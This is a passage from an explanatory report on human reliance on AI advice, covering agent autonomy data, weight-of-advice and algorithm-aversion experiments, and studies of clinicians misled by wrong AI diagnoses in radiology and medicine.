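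The category includes researching possible customers, filling in missing customer data and drafting cold emails, so part of the growth may be in work that nobody outside the company saw. A salesperson may also edit a draft before sending it. The figures show that firms are automating more of the work that leads up to contacting customers, but not how many emails were sent without an employee reading them first.

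Anthropic's separate study of agents found signs of more caution. It examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as searching a database or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound on the involvement shown in the records, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a company may review an agent's output later, outside the records Anthropic can see.

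The 0.8% figure is the share of actions that are irreversible, not the share of agents that contact people unsupervised. Suppose a sales agent makes 49 tool calls to look up a company, its staff and its recent purchases, then sends one email. Only 2% of its actions are irreversible, but every company it researches receives an email. Software engineering lowers the average further, because it accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the sample and an agent there may make dozens of edits without writing to anyone.

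One group of agents in the sample automatically sent meeting reminders to participants, with little supervision. Anthropic's model rated their autonomy at 7.6 out of 10 and their risk at 1.7. An unnecessary reminder is a small nuisance, and the wording hardly varies, so having a person check each one before it goes out would add very little.

Direct-to-recipient use can therefore grow across a company even as each employee becomes more careful. Suppose 50 employees each send 40 AI-written emails a week, ten of them without reading them first, so 25% go out unreviewed. With experience, each employee cuts the ten to five. Meanwhile, the company sets up an automated outreach system that sends 3,000 emails a week without review. Of the 5,000 AI-written emails that now go out each week, 3,250, or 65%, are unreviewed. A survey of the employees would show a decline in direct-to-recipient use, even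 though recipients get far more unreviewed emails than before.

A company also weighs mistakes differently from its staff. A sales manager may accept one clumsy cold email in 100 because the other 99 cost almost nothing. An employee writing to a client she has known for ten years could damage that relationship with a single clumsy email, which would carry her name. One of the physicians Hu and colleagues interviewed similarly said that drafts go out in the doctor's name even though the doctor didn't write them.

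Organisations can just as easily limit what users delegate. The Dutch hospital required clinicians to review every draft, so even a doctor who had come to trust the system completely could not have sent one directly. In both cases, a log of messages would mostly reflect how the organisation set up the software. The people who set it up may be very experienced with AI, but Anthropic cannot measure how long the people behind its API traffic have been using it.

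## Experiments on taking advice from people and algorithms

In advice-taking experiments, each participant decides how much of the advice to use, without rules set by an employer. Researchers can then check whether an expert who disregards advice is less accurate as a result.

### How much weight advice deserves

Many of these experiments use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, first makes an estimate alone, such as a man's weight from a photograph. She then sees an adviser's estimate, which may come from a person or an algorithm, and makes a final estimate. Researchers often pay a bonus for accurate final answers, so that participants have a reason to use good advice. They measure the advice's influence like this:

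weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first says 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, she has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the advice, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. A judge who goes from 100 to 103 after advice of 101 has a weight of 3, and researchers usually cap such values at 1.

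The best weight depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. Call the typical size of their errors (the standard error) J for the judge and A for the adviser. Assume that both are right on average and that their errors are independent. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

(1 − w)²J² + w²A²

A small w keeps most of the judge's own error, and a large w brings in most of the adviser's. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which is where wA² = (1 − w)J². Solving for w gives

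best weight = J² ÷ (J² + A²)

This is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. The table applies it to three people who use an AI with a standard error of 10. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between the person's errors and the AI's.

| Person (standard error alone) | Best weight, independent errors | Standard error with advice | Best weight, correlated errors | Standard error with advice |
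|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice (20) | 0.8 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Equal (10) | 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Expert (5) | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

So an expert who gives the AI a weight of only 0.2 isn't engaging in disuse. If she weighted the AI's estimate and her own equally, her standard error would rise to 5.6, which is worse than having no AI at all. A novice who copied the expert's 0.2 would have a standard error of 16.1 when he could have had 8.9.

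The two kinds of experience also affect the formula differently. Domain expertise lowers J, so it should lower the weight a person gives to advice. Tool experience mostly improves a person's estimate of A, so it should raise that weight if the tool turns out better than expected and lower it if worse.

People and AI systems often share errors, for example because an analyst and a model rely on the same outdated figures. With a correlation of r between their errors, the best weight becomes (J² − rJA) ÷ (J² + A² − 2rJA). At a correlation of 0.5, the novice in the table should adopt the AI's answer and the expert should ignore it. Two equals should still average their answers, but they gain less from it. Shared errors also make agreement between person and AI weaker evidence that both are right. If both are 15 units too high for the same reason, any weighted average of their answers will also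 be 15 units too high.

### Algorithm appreciation

People tend to move about 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although 50% would be best for advice from a randomly chosen peer. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people discount advice from algorithms in the same way. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the guesses.

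Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for algorithms against 0.21 for people) and how attractive a stranger would find someone (0.38 against 0.26). They also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the field, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

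But people can prefer algorithms and still use them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. If those people's errors were independent and of similar size, averaging their estimates would cut the error variance to 1/314 of one person's, and the best weight to give the algorithm's advice would be 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the single person (0.34 compared with 0.24), but fell further short of the best weight, which would have been 0.5 for the single person.

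### Experts who discount advice

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.3 typical in such experiments.

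Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The professionals and the lay people were about equally accurate when the advice came from other forecasters. When it came from an algorithm, the lay people were more accurate, and Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they discounted the advice.

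The professionals seem to have discounted the advice too much. Giving advice a weight below 0.3 is right only if the judge's error variance is less than about 43% of the adviser's. That would be hard to achieve here, because the advice on the three events was the average forecast from a forecasting tournament. The professionals also showed no such superiority when both groups received human advice.

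The harm to the professionals' accuracy is less certain, because it depends on how three events turned out. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of meeting its target, and Tesla missed it. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline. It gave Britain's formal step a 54% chance, and Britain took it. Someone who copied all three forecasts would have had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time. With different events, the professionals' caution might have looked wise. They also differed from the lay people in other ways. They were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men.

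*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* found a similar gap with advice from a language model. Its 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. About 30% counted as experts because they rated their own financial skills highest, so the label describes confidence and not necessarily knowledge. When the AI gave advice on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to its recommendation in 38.2% of the last two decisions, while the others did so in 73.4%.

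Experts who rejected the AI's advice were not necessarily wrong, even though the advice was always sound. Each question had two good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so they lost nothing by keeping their first choice. The gap between experts and non-experts remained after adjustment for whether the first choice was good, confidence, and time taken, so better first choices explain at most part of it.

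The self-rated experts also accepted less advice as the session went on, although nobody learned which answers were right. The researchers suggest that repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendations against their own judgement tired the experts. In a second group, the AI gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions, and experts accepted 53.3% of its recommendations at the end, while the other participants accepted 68.1%. However, participants in that group had also read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. Experts may have accepted more because they expected each recommendation to be more useful, even if they were just as tired.

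### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's performance, but a regular user has one. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that seeing an algorithm perform can make people less willing to rely on it, even when it outperforms them.

In their first study, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had later done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants.

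Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Yet the model was more accurate. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions studies and 90–97% larger in two studies about airline passengers. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on their own judgment.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In one of the airline studies, the task was to rank the 50 US states by number of departing passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to get about 30 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected 15 or 16, which was closer to the actual six but still too high. Their mistake was to turn to their own predictions, which got about two states right. Even so, the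 shift was moderate. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

The evidence from replications is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues reran the airline study with 1,036 people instead of 410 because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect held up, but among people who had seen the model beat them, it was statistically significant only in the larger study. Logg and colleagues later gave the airline task to 403 people without showing them any results. Two thirds chose the model over themselves, and 88% chose it over another participant. People in the original study's equivalent group had been roughly indifferent between the model and themselves. Logg and colleagues' result supports the view that people don't start out averse to algorithms,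 but their experiment didn't test what happens after people see errors. They also describe older work by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

Claude Code's heaviest users hand over more as they gain experience, whereas aversion after errors would, by itself, lead them to hand over less. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, while a programmer can stop the agent or undo its work. Another is survivorship, because someone who abandons a coding agent after it deletes the wrong folder never reaches 750 sessions. Aversion to errors could therefore be common among new users but rarely seen among experienced ones.

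### Letting people adjust the answer

The same team, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), tested the first of these differences in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They had 288 people predict high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule ten of the 20 predictions. People in these two groups made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model.

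Participants needed very little control over a model to be willing to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. Those allowed two percentiles adjusted the forecasts by only 1.3 on average, a tiny amount compared with the model's typical error. Supplementary studies by the same team repeated both findings, one of them with a different forecasting task.

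The third study is more like using a real tool, because participants used the model for ten predictions and learned how well they had done before choosing a method for the next ten. People who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

This may help explain why people who would never let an AI write to their patients unsupervised like having it write drafts for them to review. Editing a draft gives a doctor the kind of control that made these participants willing to use an imperfect model. But the feeling of control seems to depend very little on how much a person can change. A doctor's comfort is therefore not evidence that her review works, because she might feel as comfortable after changing only the greeting as after correcting a dangerous error.

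### What people learn without feedback

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could learn about the model because they saw the right answers. Users of a chat assistant often don't see them, since they ask about things they don't know and may not find out for months, if ever, whether the advice was good.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

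In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The last figure looks alarming because there were only two possible answers, so a student could do very well by choosing the opposite of what a consistently wrong assistant recommends.

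Some of this may be reasonable, though. Suppose a student starts out as confident in the assistant as if she had seen it get eight of ten questions right. After four wrong answers, she would put its record at eight out of 14, or 57%. The students felt unsure about the fifth question, and they had answered only about half of such questions correctly, so following the assistant would still be sensible. Four conversations are also few compared with most people's earlier use of AI.

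When students received no feedback, however, they didn't learn which assistants were reliable. Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, participants followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, and the researchers conclude that the assistants' records made no difference. In general, reliance started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than growing as an assistant proved reliable. These assistants were instructed to be persuasive, so people might notice an ordinary assistant's mistakes more easily.

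People without feedback have to judge an adviser by other signs. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes that people infer an adviser's expertise from its confidence as well as its track record. A chat assistant can sound as confident when it has made something up as when it is right, so someone who uses one for months may become familiar with its manner without getting better at judging its accuracy.

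In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who reported using generative AI more often outside the experiment relied more on its advice about planning an event. They received advice only twice. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to become a frequent user, so people who find AI advice convincing may use it more. By contrast, Logg and colleagues found that people who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice, regardless of its source.

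### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

The formula for the best weight to give advice assumes that the adviser's accuracy is fixed, but a chat assistant's accuracy varies from task to task.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked through ten questions in each of three tasks, in varying order, with what they believed was one AI system. No model was answering live. In what they call "controlled simulations", the researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. Before each question, participants decided whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

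Participants carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with an estimate ten percentage points higher began the next with an estimate about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 85% of the time would thus start the grammar task with an estimate about nine points higher than someone who thought it was right 55% of the time, although the AI got seven in ten grammar questions wrong.

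Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. If a person doesn't know how good a system is in general, its performance on one task is some evidence about the next, and a carryover of three points in ten may be about right for many real assistants. Part of the carryover may also come from people who are optimistic about AI in every task. It would clearly be a mistake, though, to hold on to the old belief after seeing evidence from the new task.

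Participants did this to some extent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, determines how far each answer should move them. For example, someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get eight of ten questions right, should lower her estimate to eight out of 11, or 73%, after one wrong answer. That is a drop of about seven points. The researchers estimated how firmly each participant held their first belief by asking how a single right or wrong answer would change it. Participants then moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would be a drop of three or four points.

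Slow updating is consistent with the abrupt loss of faith in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. The people in the airline study who had watched the model still expected it to get 15 or 16 states exactly right, when it would get six, so their beliefs had also changed too little. They abandoned the model despite overestimating it, perhaps because they overestimated themselves as well. People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment also let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Experience with a tool can therefore improve people's beliefs about it without improving their decisions, if they remain wrong about their own accuracy.

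### Rating advice highly without following it

People can also think well of advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

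Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than the human advice, and the AI as more rational and trustworthy. Each difference was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

One reason may be that the AI affirmed what people were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the advisers suggested an amount, the averages were almost the same, £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from people. If an adviser mostly agrees with people's first decisions, even those who always follow its advice will change little. This is also why researchers can't calculate a weight of advice when the advice matches the first estimate.

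This is the reverse of what Rahman and colleagues found with stock rankings, where personalised arguments changed people's choices but not their ratings of the AI. As with the stock rankings, the experiment can't show whether reliance was appropriate, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. Maier and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out a modest effect. The £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice could be due to chance, but they found only weak evidence that the true difference was zero.

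## Clinicians given wrong AI advice

An expert's scepticism should be most useful when the advice is wrong. Medicine is a good place to test this because researchers can give doctors cases with an established diagnosis and control which cases come with wrong advice.

### Radiology experiments from 2021 to 2024

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

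Radiologists were right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 38% for the other clinicians. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of these cases right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other clinicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but labeling it as AI advice made no significant difference to either group's diagnostic accuracy.

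That is only weak evidence that expertise protects against bad advice. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did 38% better, so whether the advice was right mattered about equally to both groups. The radiologists may have done better than the other doctors with wrong advice simply because they are better at reading X-rays.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a larger difference. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast imaging, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's press release on the study, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

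| Readers | Number | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. But even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. That group had only five readers.

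Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. For example, if a very experienced reader would be right 70% of the time without advice, right suggestions would account for 12 points of the gap in the last row and wrong ones for about 25.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) compared radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions. The AI's mistakes were genuine rather than planted by the researchers, and it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced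 it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how AI recommendations change people's beliefs, also found automation neglect. Automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. The harm comes from the second error, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has seen.

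Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist estimates from an X-ray that a particular patient has a 10% chance of having it. The AI's estimate is 40%. If she treats this as independent evidence, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 23%. If she gives it half that weight on the log-odds scale, where independent evidence adds up, her estimate rises to 15%. But the AI's estimate may be based on a shadow that she has already considered and explained from the patient's history. In that case it adds no information, and she should have stayed at 10%. She can therefore give the AI's estimates too little weight in general and still be misled by one of them.

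*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from 140 of these radiologists to test who gained from the AI. Years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous experience with AI tools did not predict who gained. The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When the AI's probability was off by less than 20 points out of 100, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 17 points. AI errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings where the AI was off by less than 20 points.

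Experience could still protect clinicians against wrong advice. An experienced clinician who ignores the AI's advice, right or wrong, could gain as little overall as a beginner who follows all of it.

Yu and colleagues also found that weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more from AI than stronger ones. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link between skill and benefit was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who happens to do badly on them without AI will probably do better next time, whether or not the AI helps.

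### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Doctors who give the same wrong answer as an AI might have made the mistake anyway, because cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, the physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they didn't see its prediction. A fair test therefore compares how doctors handle the same cases with and without the wrong advice.

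*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does this with nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) in brain scans. The table covers scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Called scan unremarkable, without AI | Called scan unremarkable, with AI's false alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
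| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups were about equally good at clearing these scans without AI, so the difference between them with AI looks like real resistance to bad advice. However, nine readers is a very small sample.

Two other experiments found a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary-care doctors on ear infections. On its measure of automation bias, values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis. The value fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work.

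In the ear-infection study, people with more experience also held on less to wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. The score on this measure fell from 1.1 for students to 0.68 for the most experienced doctors, so stubbornness alone does not explain why the doctors resisted wrong advice.

The kind of mistake also matters. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely. But when it marked a healthy breast as suspicious, readers correctly cleared it more often (39%, up from 21%).

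A reader can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing on the screen directs her to a cancer that the AI missed. The AI's marks also came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that would otherwise have worried them. In one healthy case, where the AI's scores were 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study were much worse at dismissing false alarms, so this ability may depend on experience.

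### Language models and doctors trained to use them

Language models can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive by giving reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether AI literacy protects doctors from this. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

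Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases where its advice was flawed.

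The course didn't fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after the model gave them a biased answer. Showing them the model's chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect.

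Doctors can also recognise what a scan shows and still follow wrong advice about what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave residents (doctors in specialist training) wrong estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An experiment that scores only the category, as Dratsch and colleagues' did, could miss this kind of deference.

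Doctors also often fail to benefit from language models that are right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access could have done much better by relying on it more.

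### Misuse and disuse in the same group

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows both kinds of error in the same doctors. Professors and residents diagnosed ear conditions from endoscope images, then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final diagnosis. The AI's recommendation differed from their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Response to the AI's recommendation | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
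|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 379 | 16 |
| Rejected | 33 | 71 |

In the terms used earlier for Ana and Ben, the 379 are correct adherence and the 16 are detrimental adherence, or misuse. In the 33, the doctor rejected the AI's answer and ended up right, so the AI must have been wrong and these are corrective overrides. The 71 are detrimental overrides, or disuse, where the AI was right, but in some of them the doctor and the AI may both have been wrong.

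The doctors accepted 84–100% of the right recommendations and 13–33% of the wrong ones, depending on how those 71 divide. They told good advice from bad far better than Ben, who accepted 80% of both. Their final diagnoses were right in 412 of the 499 cases. Accepting every recommendation would have produced between 379 and 450 right answers, so their overrides may have introduced more mistakes than the 33 they corrected.

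The value of those overrides varied with experience:

| | Disagreements with AI | Rejected | Of those, ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 | 15 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 | 16 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 | 40 |

Junior residents were usually wrong when they overruled the AI. Senior residents were right about half the time, and professors did no better, though they overruled the AI twice as often as senior residents. Some expertise therefore seems to help doctors judge when to reject advice, but further seniority mostly made them reject it more often. The numbers are small, and the professors may have disagreed with the AI on different kinds of cases.

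In another 33 assessments, doctors made a correct diagnosis and the AI agreed, but they then changed it to a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found the same behaviour among doctors assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts did it significantly more often than non-experts. Perhaps being asked to decide again leads some people to doubt a correct answer. Overall, examiners in that study disregarded correct AI suggestions and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

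### Years of practice and time with the tool

Most of these experiments last a few hours, so they can't show what happens as doctors get used to a particular AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows a large American hospital system for up to five years after it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data include about 63,000 scans from that period.

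In the first year after the tool's introduction, radiologists rejected the AI's positive findings in nearly 30% of cases. The figure fell to 12% in the second year and then roughly stabilised. Years since medical school made no clear difference. Radiologists at least 21 years out of medical school agreed with 81% of positive findings and those 6 to 10 years out agreed with 87%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

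This may have been good or bad for patients. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking it properly, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't claim to know which. The figures are also for the hospital system rather than for individuals, so staff turnover and software improvements affect them.

It is also odd that the monthly rate of clot diagnoses showed no obvious change as radiologists accepted more of the AI's flags. The AI flagged about 11% of scans. If that share had stayed constant, accepting an extra 18% of its flags would have raised the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by about two percentage points. The monthly rate varied enough to hide a rise of that size, but the AI may also have raised fewer false alarms over time, which would have left radiologists less to reject.

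Individual radiologists differed greatly. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of positive findings to rejecting none. Among the most sceptical 5%, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50% by the fifth, so long exposure doesn't always lead to deference.

A radiologist's rejection rate is also a poor measure of how carefully she checks. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Agreement with the AI was 81% among those who did this for 8% of alerts, 91% among those who did it for about 26%, and 81% among those who did it for 45%. The group that looked least may have largely ignored the AI, while the group that looked most may have examined its findings and disagreed with some of them.

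To learn from experience, doctors need to notice when outcomes contradict the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an AI that wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Both types responded equally well, but physicians struggled to learn this from treating a series of patients and seeing the results. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment did learn from feedback, but they saw the correct answer each time. A doctor has to compare recovery rates across many patients, because some will recover and others won't, whatever the AI predicted.

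### How far the results apply to practice

These experiments contain far more wrong advice than most doctors would encounter. The advice was wrong in a quarter of Gaube and colleagues' cases, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and half of the cases given to Qazi and colleagues' treatment group. In the hospital system, the AI and the radiologists disagreed on only 3.3% of scans. This suggests that obvious mistakes were rare, though it isn't the AI's error rate, since both could be wrong about the same scan.

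Experience matters less to overall accuracy when the AI makes fewer mistakes. Based on Dratsch and colleagues' figures, very experienced readers would be right 71% of the time and inexperienced ones 62% if 30% of suggestions were wrong. If 3% were wrong, the figures would be 81% and 78%. This assumes that each mistake misleads people just as much when mistakes are rare. But doctors may become less watchful if the AI is nearly always right, so each mistake could be more dangerous than the experiments suggest.

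Errors can also cluster in particular kinds of advice. Radiologists in the hospital system rejected about one in six of the AI's positive findings, even though they agreed with it on almost every scan. A doctor who learns only that the AI is 97% reliable would trust its positive findings too much.

A second objection is that the cases are artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that Dratsch and colleagues simulated their AI, so they measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. Doctors may also take less care when no patient can be harmed. But Agarwal and colleagues' participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and paying participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Chen's team also found a large effect when a commercial AI made its own mistakes, though they chose a test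 set in which nearly half the suggestions were wrong.

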